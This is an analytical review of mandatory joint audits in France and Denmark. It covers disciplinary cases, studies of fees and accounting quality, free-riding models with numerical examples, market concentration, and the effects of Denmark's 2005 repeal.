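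The disciplinary rulings are more concrete. In November 2024 H2A's panel dealt with a clear case of free-riding, in which an auditor could show no work of his own on a group's consolidated accounts and had relied entirely on the audits of the individual companies and on his fellow auditor's work. In July 2025 the panel found that questionnaires and worksheets did not demonstrate a critical review, because they did not show what the other auditors had tested or how thoroughly. In an earlier case, an auditor could not excuse a thin review by saying that his colleague had refused to show him the files, since joint auditors owe each other unrestricted access.

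The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, held in December 2023 that an auditor who signs the report may not ignore the checks behind it. The court has also applied NEP 100 to companies that voluntarily appoint two auditors.

These cases show that some joint auditors leave the work to each other, but not how common this is. A panel judges only auditors whom somebody has reported or investigated. It also treats a cross-review as not done if the file contains no record of it on the day of signature. This rule is sensible for discipline, but a count of missing reviews would include careful auditors who kept poor records as well as idle ones. The count could also miss superficial reviews that a firm had documented neatly.

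H3C, by contrast, said that France had seen fewer prominent accounting scandals than similar European markets and that no major listed company had gone bankrupt because of fraud. It also said that having two auditors had helped to uncover problems at the media group Vivendi Universal and the perfume retailer Marionnaud. These two cases show that a second auditor can matter. The comparison with other countries is weaker evidence, because scandals are rare and H3C, which was defending its own regime, did not count them or adjust for the number of companies. Any fraud that both auditors missed and nobody has since discovered would also make the French record look better than it is.

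### Are French audits dearer?

Researchers have mostly compared French companies with companies elsewhere, and they disagree even about the cost. *Assessing France's joint audit requirement* (Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen, 2009) reported that French audit fees were no higher than those in other European countries. A later study by Paul André, Géraldine Broye, Christopher Pong and Alain Schatt found a large difference. It covered 210 French, 142 Italian and 279 British companies from 2007 to 2011, and adjusted for differences between the clients, changes of auditor and other services the auditor sold. In *Joint audits*, their summary of the study, André and Schatt give the following gaps.

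| Auditors of the French company | Fees above British companies | Fees above Italian companies |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 34.9% | 61.3% |
| Two Big Four firms | about 40% | about 80% |
| One Big Four firm | about 25% | about 55% |
| No Big Four firm | just over 50% | just over 50% |

Each row compares the French companies with foreign companies that had the same type of auditor. André and Schatt expected that without the joint audit rule, French fees would be close to Italian fees and below British fees, because auditors face a stricter legal regime in Britain. French fees exceeded both, so André and Schatt concluded that the rule was very likely responsible for the higher fees.

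Their figures also imply that British companies paid about 20% more than Italian ones, since French companies paid 35% more than British ones and 61% more than Italian ones. Neither Britain nor Italy required joint audits, so something else accounts for that gap, which remained after the adjustments. It may well be the legal regime, as André and Schatt supposed. But with only three countries to compare, the study cannot show whether something about France other than joint audits raised fees there.

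H3C gave a lower estimate. It called the research on cost inconclusive, but cited sources that put the additional expense at 10% to 30%, which it regarded as the price of better audits.

A fee premium does not measure how hard the auditors searched. Free-riding alone should make a joint audit cheaper. In the earlier illustration, a single monitor with a full stake spends 0.25 D on searching, two monitors with full stakes spend 0.22 D between them, and two with half stakes spend only 0.08 D between them. If French companies do pay more, then either the two firms search more, or coordination, the cross-review or compensation for legal risk adds more to the fee than reduced effort saves. André and Schatt mention coordination and legal risk, adding that each firm may charge as if it bore the same risk as the other, even when one nominally leads. Fees combine all these effects, so records of the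 hours each firm spent on each task would help to separate them.

### Are French accounts better?

Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so most of these studies use abnormal accruals as a proxy. These are the part of reported profit that is not backed by cash and that a statistical model cannot explain. André and his colleagues found that the more expensive French audits were not associated with better figures on this measure.

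Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen found that French companies with one Big Four auditor had smaller profit-increasing abnormal accruals than those with none, and that companies with two had the smallest. But companies do not choose their auditors at random. The same study found that Big Four firms were more common where ownership was widely spread and families held fewer large blocks of shares, and managers of such companies may report differently for reasons unrelated to the auditor. Every company in this comparison had two auditors, so it cannot show the effect of adding a second. Francis and colleagues said they did not know whether joint audits were better than single ones. They found that investors valued French companies more highly than Belgian ones and suggested that two auditors might inspire more confidence, but many other differences between the two countries could produce the same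 result.

The most detailed comparison, *Mandatory Joint Audit and Audit Quality* (Garcia-Blandon, Castillo-Merino and colleagues, 2021), covers the largest companies. It followed the non-financial companies in the S&P Europe 350 share index from 2009 to 2016, which gave 2,013 yearly observations from 16 countries, 282 of them French. The researchers chose large companies partly because a second firm's expertise should be most useful where the accounts are most complicated.

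Before adjustment, abnormal accruals averaged 2.0% of total assets at French companies and 2.6% elsewhere. After adjustment for size, profitability, debt and other characteristics, the French figure was 0.47 percentage points lower, with a standard error of 0.31, so the difference was not statistically significant. Garcia-Blandon and colleagues read this as similar audit quality, but their estimate is also compatible with considerably better audit quality in France. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.07 points lower to 0.14 points higher, so French accruals were unlikely to be much larger but could have been smaller by as much as 40% of the average in the other countries.

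The result also depends on which countries France is compared with. Without Britain and Ireland, where auditors face a different risk of being sued, French accruals were significantly lower, by 0.76 points. When the researchers kept only countries whose legal systems descend from French civil law, such as Belgium, Italy and Spain, the gap shrank to 0.38 points. It was no longer statistically significant, partly because this group supplied only 661 observations, which made the estimate less precise.

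A second measure suggested the opposite. Investors usually expect profits to grow, so a manager whose profits would otherwise have fallen slightly has a reason to report a small rise instead. Garcia-Blandon and colleagues therefore looked for companies whose profit had risen by no more than 2% since the previous year. The odds of such a small rise were about 2.4 times as high for French companies as for the others, with a range from roughly 1.6 to 3.6. They were still more than twice as high when French companies were compared with those in countries with similar legal systems. The researchers concluded that joint audits might even lower quality.

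A small rise in profit can also be genuine, since slow, steady companies often report one. The French companies' revenue grew by 3.4% a year on average, compared with 5.1% elsewhere, and the statistical model for this measure did not adjust for growth. If managers were turning small decreases in profit into small increases, small decreases should have been unusually rare in France, but the study did not report whether they were.

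Researchers responding to a British proposal for compulsory joint audits reached a more favourable view. Using a large sample of European companies, they found that higher fees in France went together with lower audit risk, the risk that an auditor approves accounts containing a serious error. They also looked at how readily auditors warned that a company might not survive, and took the results as a sign of better audits. They interpreted the higher fees as payment for additional effort, which would contradict a strong version of free-riding, in which adding a second firm makes both idle. But they inferred this effort from the fees, and audit risk is no easier to observe than audit quality, so their conclusion depends on the proxy they used for it. The evidence from warnings is also contested, as Garcia-Blandon and colleagues cite a 2019 argument that joint auditors may be less willing to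 issue them.

### Why the comparisons disagree

All of these studies have to separate the effect of having two auditors from the effect of being French. Almost every large French company has been under the rule for decades, so researchers have no recent set of similar French companies with a single auditor to use as a comparison. The exempt companies are mainly those without consolidated accounts, which have simpler businesses.

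One difference between France and other countries is ownership. In the S&P Europe 350 sample, insiders and other large holders owned 26% of the shares of the average French company and 18% elsewhere. A controlling family can watch the managers itself and may care less about meeting a profit target, but it may also want to hide dealings between the company and its other interests. Adjusting for the percentage of shares held accounts for this difference only if ownership has the same effect in every country.

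The countries' laws also differ in ways other than the number of auditors they require. British auditors face a greater threat of being sued, and during the period Italy had different rules on how long a company could keep its audit firm. Either difference can affect both fees and the care that auditors take. A researcher can choose countries that resemble France more closely, as Garcia-Blandon and colleagues did, but this leaves fewer companies to study. Following the same companies for longer doesn't help much, because the French rule does not change during the period. The 282 French observations come from only about 40 companies, which all share one regulator, one court system and one economy.

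The studies therefore do not establish how much the second French auditor adds. They offer stronger evidence of higher fees than of any change in the accounts. Auditors could be free-riding without affecting these figures if the cross-review compensated for it or if accruals were too crude a measure to detect it.

### Room for smaller firms

Supporters of the rule also argue that it keeps the audit market open to smaller firms, regardless of its effect on audit quality. A company that must appoint two auditors can choose a smaller firm as one of them, and that firm gains experience working alongside a larger one. Piot and Kermiche (2016), in *The Audit Market Dynamics in a Mandatory Joint Audit Setting*, tested whether the French market stays open in this way. They grouped companies by whether they employed two Big Four firms, one, or none, and estimated how often companies moved between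 groups. If these rates stay constant, they determine the share of companies that will eventually be in each group.

For example, suppose that each year 5% of companies with a mixed pair switch to two Big Four firms, and 10% of those with two Big Four firms switch to a mixed pair. Whatever the shares were at the start, they settle when equal numbers of companies switch each way, which happens when one third of companies have two Big Four firms.

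Piot and Kermiche found that the French system kept the market open and limited the dominance of the Big Four in the long run. They saw little economic reason for companies to move to two Big Four firms, and they attributed the success of pairs with at least one smaller firm partly to changes such as more concentrated ownership. In their view, governments that want a less concentrated market need not require companies to include a smaller firm. However, their forecast assumes that companies will keep switching at the same rates, and their method does not show what the French market would look like if companies had single auditors.

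In France a fifth network, Mazars, competes with the Big Four on a similar scale. In 2018 each of the five collected between 13.6% and 22.3% of the audit fees paid by public-interest entities, and together they collected 88%. Their share of appointments at these entities was lower, at 68.8% in 2024. Smaller firms therefore hold many appointments, but at clients or in roles that pay much less.

The number of auditors with public-interest clients is also falling. Counting both firms and individual practitioners, there were 379 in 2018, 283 in 2021 and 219 in 2024. H2A attributes the decline partly to the shrinking number of such clients and partly to individuals transferring their work to firms. These factors may not explain the whole decline, because the number of public-interest entities fell by 10% between 2021 and 2024, while the number of audit firms serving them, excluding individuals,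 fell by 17%. Smaller firms are still leaving despite the two-auditor rule, though the rule may have slowed their departure.

When the largest companies change auditors, one large firm often replaces another. La Lettre's *KPMG va reprendre sa casquette de commissaire aux comptes chez TotalEnergies* (2026) reported in November that TotalEnergies had chosen KPMG to succeed EY from the 2028 financial year. La Lettre expects the appointment to do serious harm to KPMG's consulting business. Auditors have to limit the other services they sell to a client, so a company that needs two auditors also gives up two potential consultants. The firms that already advise it may be unable to bid for the audit.

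Concentration also affects how joint auditors treat each other. In 2022 H3C counted six firms auditing the 35 French companies in the CAC 40, the main Paris share index. Six firms can form only 15 pairs, so the same firms must work together at several companies. A firm that does careless work at one company risks a harsher review, or less cooperation, from the same partner at another. But the two firms may also find it convenient not to look too closely at each other's files at any of the companies they share.

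## How a large and a small audit firm divide one audit

When a French company appoints one Big Four firm and one much smaller firm, the two auditors have different costs and different amounts to lose. *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) builds the first theoretical model of joint audits around these two differences. It concludes that such a pair gathers weaker evidence than the large firm would alone. The European Commission had favoured this kind of pair in 2010 as a way for smaller firms to take part in large audits.

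### What the firms choose and what they share

Each firm in the model chooses how precise to make its evidence about the accounts. Precision here is the inverse of an estimate's variance, so it rises as the likely error shrinks. The precisions of independent estimates add up. If two auditors independently value a warehouse, each with a typical error of €1 million, the average of their figures has a typical error of about €700,000. This supports the common view that two auditors are better than one, but it assumes each firm's effort is fixed.

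Precise evidence takes staff time to gather, and Deng and colleagues assumed that each extra unit of it costs a large firm less than a small one. If the accounts later prove wrong, the two firms share the misstatement costs, including lawsuits and lost reputation, with the large firm bearing more. Better evidence from either firm protects both, so each can save money by relying on the other's work.

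Deng and colleagues compared joint audits with an audit by a single large firm. Two large firms together produce equally precise evidence for a lower fee. A large firm and a small one together produce less precise evidence than the large firm alone. Their combined fee is also lower than the large firm's if the small firm is nearly as efficient as the large one and the large one bears most of the misstatement costs.

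The fees depend on how quickly a firm's costs rise as it does more of the audit. Lobo, Paugam and colleagues (2013) summarised a 2012 draft of the model in *Effect of Joint Auditor Pair Composition on Conservatism*. They attributed the saving from sharing an audit to time pressure, because one firm that must finish the whole audit by a deadline may pay more for the work than two firms together would if each did half.

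### An illustration with a total stake of 10

An invented example, simpler than the model itself, reproduces these results. Suppose that each unit of effort, from either firm, lowers the expected loss from a misstatement by 10. Effort e costs a large firm e²/2, so a little more effort costs e per unit. A large firm that bears a share s of the loss gains 10s per unit and stops where

e = 10s

A single large firm bears the whole loss and supplies 10 units of effort. Two large firms that each bear half the loss supply 5 units each, for the same total. If a large firm bears 70% of the loss and a small firm 30%, and effort costs the small firm twice as much (e² instead of e²/2), the large firm supplies 7 units. The small firm stops where 2e = 3, so it supplies 1.5 units and the pair supplies 8.5.

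Suppose competition holds the fees in the table to the cost of the work plus the losses the firms expect to bear.

| Auditors | Effort | Total effort | Cost of the work | Fee compared with one large firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large firm | 10 | 10 | 50 | – |
| Two large firms, 50% of the stake each | 5 and 5 | 10 | 25 | 25 lower |
| Large firm with 70%, small firm with 30% | 7 and 1.5 | 8.5 | 26.75 | 8.25 lower |

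The mixed pair spends 23.25 less on the work than the single firm but leaves expected losses 15 higher. If the small firm's costs are k times those of the large firm, the mixed pair charges less than the single firm when

k < (1 + s)/(1 − s)

where s is the large firm's share of the loss. With a share of 70%, the small firm's costs can be up to 5.7 times as high before the mixed pair becomes dearer. With a share of 50%, the limit is 3 times. In the example, then, a larger share for the large firm makes up for a less efficient partner. The 2012 draft, as Lobo and colleagues described it, likewise treated either condition as enough, whereas the published paper names both.

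Total effort falls from 10 to 8.5 because 30% of the stake has moved from the large firm, which would have supplied 3 units of effort for it, to the small firm, which supplies 1.5. Neither firm in the example reacts to its partner. The large firm supplies 7 units whatever the small one does, because each unit is always worth 7 to it.

If the firms did react to each other, the drop would be smaller. Suppose that early effort prevents more loss than later effort, so that the value of another unit is 20 minus the total already supplied. One large firm, or two with equal stakes, would still supply 10. The mixed pair would supply 9.2, because the shortage of evidence makes further work more valuable. The large firm does most of the additional work and now supplies 7.6. This version is closer to the free-riding that Deng and colleagues describe.

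Two large firms also free-ride, even though together they gather as much evidence as the single firm. Sharing the work lowers its cost, so a pair should gather more evidence than one firm would. If each firm bore the whole loss, each would supply 10 units, and all 20 would be worth their cost. Because each bears only half the loss, each supplies only 5.

The exact tie between one large firm and two also depends on the cost formula. In the example, the cost of a further unit doubles when effort doubles. If it quadrupled, two large firms with half stakes would supply about 14 units between them. If it rose by only about 40%, they would supply 5. So whether a second equal firm increases or reduces the total evidence depends on how steeply auditors' costs rise, which has to be estimated from data on real audits.

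Deng and colleagues left out any fixed cost of coordinating two firms. They acknowledged that a large enough coordination cost would make two large firms more expensive than one, and discussed this when considering why few companies voluntarily choose joint audits.

The 2012 draft also covered whether auditors would report what they found. In its analysis, buying off two auditors costs more than buying off one, which is the main argument for appointing several supervisors, but a company with two auditors can also shop between them for the more favourable opinion. The second effect outweighed the first, so joint audits made auditors less independent whether the second firm was large or small. The published paper compares only precision and fees.

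### Firms that help each other

Two firms may also improve each other's work, for example when one knows the client's industry and the other knows the countries where it operates. *The effects of joint audits on audit quality and audit costs* (Biehl, Bleibtreu and Stefani, 2021) models this synergy together with free-riding to explain why studies of joint audits contradict each other. A joint audit can be both better and cheaper than a single audit if there is enough synergy, but when there is little, perhaps because the firms are rivals, coordination problems can make it both worse and more expensive.

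Modest differences in how well the two firms cooperate could decide the outcome. In the example above, the mixed pair would match a single large firm if cooperation made each unit of effort 8.5% more valuable, because both firms would then also work more. If rivalry made each unit 10% less valuable, two large firms would achieve 8.1 instead of 10.

Biehl and colleagues found that quality is high and costs are low when both firms have similarly high expertise. One firm is most likely to free-ride when their expertise differs. In that case, giving more work to the expert firm can raise quality and lower costs, but an uneven split between similar firms can do harm. The example shows a comparable pattern even without synergy.

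| Split of the stake | Two large firms: total effort | Two large firms: fee saving | Large and small firm: total effort | Large and small firm: fee saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 10 | 25 | 7.5 | 6.25 |
| 70/30 | 10 | 21 | 8.5 | 8.25 |
| 90/10 | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 4.25 |

The savings are relative to an audit by one large firm, and the large firm in the mixed pair does the larger share of the work. An uneven split produces more evidence in the mixed pair and, up to a point, also lowers the fee, whereas between two large firms it wastes money without producing more evidence.

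The result of a study that averages over all joint audits therefore depends on which pairs are in its sample. Lobo and colleagues made the same point about the empirical research, and compared types of pair instead of comparing joint audits with single ones.

### Who insists on writing down goodwill?

Lobo and colleagues studied goodwill, the part of an acquisition's price that exceeds the value of the assets the buyer can identify. A company must write down its goodwill, which is called booking an impairment, when the acquired business is no longer worth what the accounts state. Managers have an incentive to delay this, and can do so with optimistic growth forecasts. Goodwill averaged 27% of total assets at the companies in the study, which were the non-financial members of the SBF 120, an index of the largest companies on the Paris exchange. The data covered 2006 to 2009, including the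 financial crisis, when many acquisitions lost value.

About 55% of the sample had at least one auditor from outside the Big Four. Poorly performing companies were more likely to book an impairment if they had one Big Four auditor and one smaller one than if they had two Big Four auditors. The version of the study published in 2017 also found that the mixed pairs' clients booked larger impairments. Companies with two Big Four auditors disclosed less about their impairments when they booked them, but companies with mixed pairs did not. Mazars (2022), the fifth large network in France, quoted these findings in a submission to the European Commission that argued for a compulsory second check on large audits.

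This ranking is the reverse of the one in Deng and colleagues' model, where two large firms gather better evidence than a mixed pair. Lobo and colleagues explained the ranking by how much the large firm stands to lose. Two Big Four firms have similar reputations to protect, so they share the loss about equally and may each rely on the other to object. A Big Four firm with a small partner expects to bear nearly all the loss.

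The perfume retailer Marionnaud had two joint auditors, KPMG and a small French firm, Cofirec. In 2007 the French financial markets regulator fined KPMG €100,000 and its partner on the audit €40,000 over misstatements in Marionnaud's accounts for 2002 to 2004. It cleared Cofirec, reasoning that such a small firm lacked the means and skill to spot the problems when it reviewed KPMG's work. If small firms can expect such treatment, they have little reason to look hard for misstatements, even if the law makes them jointly liable.

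The large firm's greater stake alone cannot explain the result. In the example, a mixed pair approaches 10 units of effort as the large firm's share approaches 100%, but it never does better than two large firms. A more plausible explanation is that auditing goodwill depends more on an auditor's firmness than on its ability to find things out, because poor results are already visible and the auditor has to reject an optimistic forecast. Deng and colleagues' published model covers how much the auditors find out, while the impairments may show whether they stand up to managers afterwards.

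The comparison also assumes that companies with equally poor results needed similar impairments. Companies choose their auditors, so those with two Big Four firms may have differed in ways that affected the value of their acquisitions. Lobo and colleagues adjusted for this choice and found stronger results, although the adjustment is limited by the data on why companies chose their auditors.

Other French studies disagree. Francis and colleagues found that companies with two Big Four auditors had the smallest profit-increasing abnormal accruals, which favours the large pair. Chihi and Mhirsi found the opposite in 2013 with 891 observations and a similar measure. Marmousez studied 177 listed companies at the end of 2003 and found that profits reflected bad news sooner than good news at companies with mixed pairs, but not at those with two Big Four firms. Marmousez suggested that two firms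 with the same methods and the same reputation at risk rely on each other too much.

### The finding against balanced work

The French rules favour a division of the work no more uneven than 60/40. In *Joint Audits: Does the Allocation of Audit Work Affect Audit Quality and Audit Fees?*, Haak, Muraz and Zieseniß (2018) found that audits had lower quality and higher fees when the work was divided more evenly.

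Haak and colleagues studied large listed French companies, with 452 yearly observations in which exactly two firms shared the audit. The data cover 2009 to 2012, according to *Effects of and experiences with joint audit* (Dijkgraaf, Hoogstins and Maasland, 2021), a review for the Dutch finance ministry that mistakenly lists the study under Denmark. To analyse fees, Haak and colleagues used a fixed-effects model, which compares each company with itself in different years. This removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as their industry, but not of changes that happen together, such as when a merger alters both the fee and the way the auditors share it.

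Haak and colleagues measured audit quality in two ways, by abnormal accruals and by signs that managers had rounded up profits. A manager whose company has earned €19.9 million may prefer to report €20 million. If many managers do so, the second digit of reported profits is too often a 0 and too seldom a 9. In genuine figures that follow Benford's law, a regularity in the digits of many sets of numbers, the second digit is 0 about 12% of the time and 9 about 8.5% of the time. They compared the digits of profits reported under balanced and unbalanced audits. A broader test of all ten digits at once found no significant departure from the expected pattern in one of the two groups. They replied that managers can round up profits without disturbing the whole pattern, which is true, but it means the result depends on a few digits.

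They also didn't know how many hours each firm had worked, so they used its share of the fee to measure its share of the work. This would make a firm that charges more per hour seem to have done more of the work than it did.

If the finding is right, the models may explain why balance makes a mixed pair's audit worse. In the table of splits, moving from 70/30 to 50/50 reduces the mixed pair's effort from 8.5 to 7.5 and raises the fee by 2, the same combination that Haak and colleagues found. A rule about hours could do more damage than the table suggests, because it can move work to the small firm without moving any of the loss, so that the firm with more to do still has little at stake. A 2020 literature review by Bédard and Schatt, which Dijkgraaf and colleagues summarise, also concluded that an even split between a Big Four firm and a smaller one gives no better quality for the price.

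However, balanced audits may often involve two Big Four firms, because small firms in mixed pairs often receive much less than 40% of the fee, as Lobo and colleagues noted. Comparing balanced with unbalanced audits could then partly mean comparing Big Four pairs with mixed pairs, and the lower quality of balanced audits would repeat the goodwill result. The finding would then fit Biehl and colleagues' model badly, since they expect uneven work to be harmful when the firms are alike. Comparing different splits within each type of pair would show which explanation is correct.

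A third explanation is coordination, which Haak and colleagues mentioned along with free-riding. Firms with equal roles have more to agree on than a leader and a junior partner. This would explain the higher fees. Deng and colleagues' model cannot explain them for two large firms because it includes no coordination costs.

Haak and colleagues likened unbalanced joint audits to single audits and suggested that their results are relevant to the choice between one auditor and two. The comparison is loose, because a firm that receives 10% of the fee still has to review its partner's work and sign the report.

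An experiment with Dutch auditors gives more direct evidence on shared responsibility. Hoos and colleagues (2019), as described by Dijkgraaf and colleagues, asked senior auditors and partners from a Big Four firm to judge whether a company could stay in business. The auditors worked under a joint audit, an internal review or no review. All three groups considered about as many facts and took about as long, which is evidence against simple shirking. The auditors under internal review were significantly more sceptical than the others, and those in the joint audit were the least sceptical. The researchers suggested that those in the joint audit were more lenient because two firms would share the consequences of a mistake. The experiment covered only one judgement and involved no real partner firm or client.

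### Fees for pairs of large firms

The evidence that two large firms charge less than one is weak. In André and Schatt's comparison, French companies with two Big Four auditors paid much more than British and Italian companies with one. Comparisons within France, where the same law covers every pair of auditors, give conflicting results on whether a second Big Four firm saves money. Gonthier-Besacier and Schatt, using data for 2002, found significantly lower fees when both auditors were Big Four firms. Audousset-Coulier, using data for 2002 and 2003, found that companies paid 38.5% more with one Big Four auditor than with none, and 45.9% more with two than with none. The difference between one and two was not statistically significant.

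Evidence on how the split affects fees also conflicts. A 2008 Danish study by Thinggaard and Kiertzner found that balanced audits were cheaper at large companies. When Denmark stopped requiring two auditors, companies that dropped one received a discount only if one firm had dominated the audit.

Adding a fixed coordination cost could reconcile the model with high French fees, but it would also make the prediction about fees hard to refute, because a cost that nobody has measured could explain a premium of any size. If the higher fees instead pay for additional effort, as *Mandated joint audits* (2026) concludes, the two firms together do more work than one would, and the model is wrong about effort as well as coordination.

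### Which auditors would companies choose?

The theoretical models take the pair of auditors as given, but under most proposed rules the company would choose it. Guo, Koch and Zhu (2017), in *Joint audit, audit market structure, and consumer surplus*, used French and British data from 2006 to 2012 to estimate which pairs companies would choose if a country with single audits began to require two auditors. They used the pairs that companies chose under a joint audit rule to infer how much different kinds of company value different auditors, then applied these preferences to companies in a market with single audits.

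Dijkgraaf and colleagues considered three versions of a joint-audit rule. A plain requirement for two auditors reduced the Big Four's share of clients, and the gains went mainly to the largest of the other firms. Requiring at least one auditor from outside the Big Four reduced their share only slightly more. With a compulsory 50/50 split, the benefit to small firms disappeared. They suggest that large companies would appoint two Big Four firms in that case because they do not trust a smaller firm with half of the audit.

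This creates a dilemma for a government that wants both careful audits and more competition. In Deng and colleagues' model, hiring two large firms avoids the loss of evidence that comes with a mixed pair, and an equal-split rule would push companies to do so. But that rule would also keep out the smaller firms it was meant to help. An uneven split lets those firms in, but gives them less of the work and probably less reason to do it well.

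Who gets the work can also affect how carefully auditors do it later. Bleibtreu and Stefani (2021), in *Audit Regulations, Audit Market Structure, and Financial Reporting Quality*, point out that a firm's market share determines how much it depends on any one client, and so how willing it is to challenge that client. A small firm that wins part of a very large audit may come to depend on that client. Bleibtreu and Stefani think studies of audit rules have mixed results partly because most of them leave this effect out.

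Guo and colleagues also estimated a substantial loss of consumer surplus, the value that companies get from their auditors beyond what they pay. Companies lose because they can no longer give the whole audit to the firm they like best, though being able to combine two firms offsets part of the loss. According to Dijkgraaf and colleagues, the loss was largest under the 50/50 rule. The estimate depends on British companies wanting the same things from their auditors as French companies do. It also measures the preferences of the audited companies, so it would count an undemanding auditor as a benefit if the client preferred one, and it leaves out the investors who rely on the audit report.

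## Denmark: the end of compulsory joint audits in 2005

Denmark dropped a rule like the French one, so researchers can compare the same companies with two auditors and with one. According to Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues, Danish law required from 1930 to 2004 that listed and state-owned companies appoint two independent auditors. H2A's *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark* dates the law for listed companies to 1973, but it also traces joint audits to the 1930s, when both countries introduced them after financial scandals.

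### How the Danish rule wore away

Danish law had no rule on how the two firms should share the work or the fees. One firm often billed more than 80% of the total, a split that the French regulator would presume to be unbalanced.

*Institutionally Sustaining or Abandoning Mandatory Joint Audits* (2023), by Fatma Jemaa, Kim Klarskov Jeppesen and Nadia Mhirsi, compares France and Denmark. According to H2A's summary of the paper, large audit networks in both countries tried to get round the joint audit rule in the 1980s, which brought them into conflict with local firms. In France, a 1993 report found that both auditors belonged to the same network at a fifth of the 100 largest companies. The French profession banned this practice the same year and later added further rules. In Denmark, the local firms defended joint audits mainly by arguing for them. A 1995 note recommended that both auditors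 take part in every stage, from planning to the final report, but it set no minimum share of the work for either.

Danes began to use the term "lunch auditor" for a firm that attended a few meetings, read the audit plan and the summary, and signed the report, while the other firm carried out the entire audit. This is Varian's extreme case, in which one party supplies all the effort. Such audits were apparently not widespread, but people came to use the name for second auditors in general.

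After a major scandal at a listed company, the Danish parliament passed a law in 2001 that made the second auditor optional from 1 January 2005. *Joint Audit The Bottom Line*, a briefing by the International Federation of Accountants, quotes the act as describing the old rule as an "unnecessary financial burden on companies". Supporters of the repeal also assumed a single auditor would get a better view of the whole company.

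The French regulator credits its own rules with preserving joint audits in France, but the dates only partly support this. France adopted its present standard on balanced work in 2007, after the Danish repeal, so that standard cannot explain why joint audits survived the 1990s in France but not in Denmark. The 1993 ban is a more likely explanation. A Danish rule on sharing the work might not have improved the audits, since Haak and colleagues found lower audit quality in France where the firms divided the work more evenly.

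### An imperfect natural experiment

Holm and Thinggaard (2014), in *Leaving a joint audit system*, called the Danish repeal a natural experiment. In a natural experiment, an outside event such as a new law changes the circumstances of some people or companies for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study. Studying the repeal has an advantage over comparing France with its neighbours, because the companies have the same courts, regulator and business culture before and after the change.

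The law let each company decide whether and when to drop its second auditor. H2A reports that 68% of listed companies had a single auditor in 2005, 78% in 2006, 82% in 2007 and 98% in 2019. The first companies to switch may have been those whose second auditor contributed least. In that case, their experience would understate what a second auditor adds at other companies.

Some evidence suggests that the companies that kept two auditors differed from the others. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues summarise a study of 116 companies in which those with two auditors bought fewer non-audit services from their auditors. A board that worries about its auditors' independence may also insist on careful accounts, however many auditors it has.

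Denmark also lacks an obvious comparison group, because the law changed for all listed companies at once. The companies had more than three years' notice, so an audit firm that expected to lose a client in 2005 could have cut its effort or its price before then. The last years of the old rule may therefore not show how joint audits normally worked.

International accounting standards took effect in the same year as the repeal. They changed how listed companies measured their assets and profits, which can alter abnormal accruals even if managers and auditors behave as before. They also gave auditors extra work, which may have raised fees just as companies were dropping their second auditor, hiding part of any saving. Researchers can analyse companies that had adopted the new standards separately from those that had not, but this leaves fewer companies in each group.

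The groups are small to begin with. The Copenhagen exchange has only about 200 listed companies, and most studies leave out banks and insurers. By 2009, only 19 of 182 Danish companies had more than one auditor, according to figures cited in *Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?*

### Did companies save money?

The longest study, *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit* (Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen, 2017), covered non-financial listed companies from 2002 to 2010 and found higher fees under joint audits. Dijkgraaf and colleagues estimated the difference at about 10% to 25%. The fee difference was present in the first two years after the repeal and had faded after three years.

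The fee gap faded, which suggests that some of the early gap came from temporary discounts for companies that switched to a single auditor. If a second firm always added coordination costs, the companies that kept joint audits should have continued to pay more. By the end of the period, however, 95% of the companies in the sample had switched, so the later comparisons rest on very few joint audits.

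The fee result also changed between versions of the study. *Struggle over joint audit*, the 2012 version by Lesage, Ratzinger and Kettunen, used Danish data for the same years and found no significant link between joint audits and either audit fees alone or total fees paid to auditors. Danish fee data are hard to compare over time because companies reported two categories of fees until 2007 and four from 2008. Companies also differed in which services they put in each category.

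Holm and Thinggaard (2014) studied the first switches to a single auditor, using data for 2005 and 2006. They used one statistical model to explain the level of a company's audit fee by characteristics such as its size, and another to explain the change in the fee. Companies that switched paid less for a short time, but only if one firm had dominated the joint audit.

Free-riding could produce this pattern. Suppose a company paid one firm 85 to do all the work and a lunch auditor 15. The company could drop the lunch auditor and save 15. If two firms had each done half the work for 50, the remaining firm would have to take over the other half and would want to be paid for it. But a saving from dropping a free-rider should last, and the Danish discounts did not. Holm and Thinggaard attributed the discounts to bargaining rather than lasting gains in efficiency. They argued that when one firm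 dominates, auditors have more bargaining power over the client and more reason to offer an introductory discount.

In their review, Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues reported that in a 2011 draft of the study, the discount came mainly from companies where both firms had held a significant share of the audit. The published result is the opposite. Either the result reversed between versions or the review misdescribed the draft.

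A third study by the same two researchers, from 2016, comes closest to measuring free-riding. Dijkgraaf and colleagues summarise its results for 2005 to 2008. Companies with two auditors generally paid no more than those with one large firm, but they did pay more if they paired a large firm with a small one that received less than a quarter of the fees. Holm and Thinggaard suggested that the small firm might be free-riding, so that the large firm had to use more resources. The large firm could also have been charging for the risk of signing a report with a weak partner, and fees alone cannot separate these explanations. Either way, the result goes against Deng and colleagues' model, in which a large firm that bears most of the loss can share an audit with a small one for less than it would charge alone.

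Thinggaard and Kiertzner (2006) studied audit fees from 2002, before the repeal and the first year in which companies on the Copenhagen exchange had to disclose what they paid their auditors. They found that balanced audits were cheaper at larger companies, and thought competition between the two firms was the most likely reason. In both their data and the 2016 study, audits cost more when the second auditor had a marginal role than when it had an active one.

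Ittonen and Peni, whose work Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues review, examined 715 companies in Denmark, Finland and Sweden in 2007 and found lower fees at those that chose two auditors, which does not fit with a general premium for joint audits. Estimates for roughly the same period thus range from a premium of up to 25% to a discount, even though fees are the easiest effect for researchers to measure.

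### Did the accounts get worse?

In the earlier illustration with one flaw and two monitors, removing one monitor makes a miss slightly more likely if each bore the full loss, but less likely if they had split the loss and the remaining monitor now bears it all. If the second monitor was a lunch auditor and the first already worked as if alone, the chance of a miss stays the same. A repeal could therefore make audits slightly worse, clearly better or no different, depending on how the firms had behaved.

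Lesage and colleagues found no significant link between joint audits and abnormal accruals. They also tested whether companies reported profits that just reached a target, a sign that managers may have adjusted the figures, and again found no difference. They concluded that better audits could not explain the higher fees.

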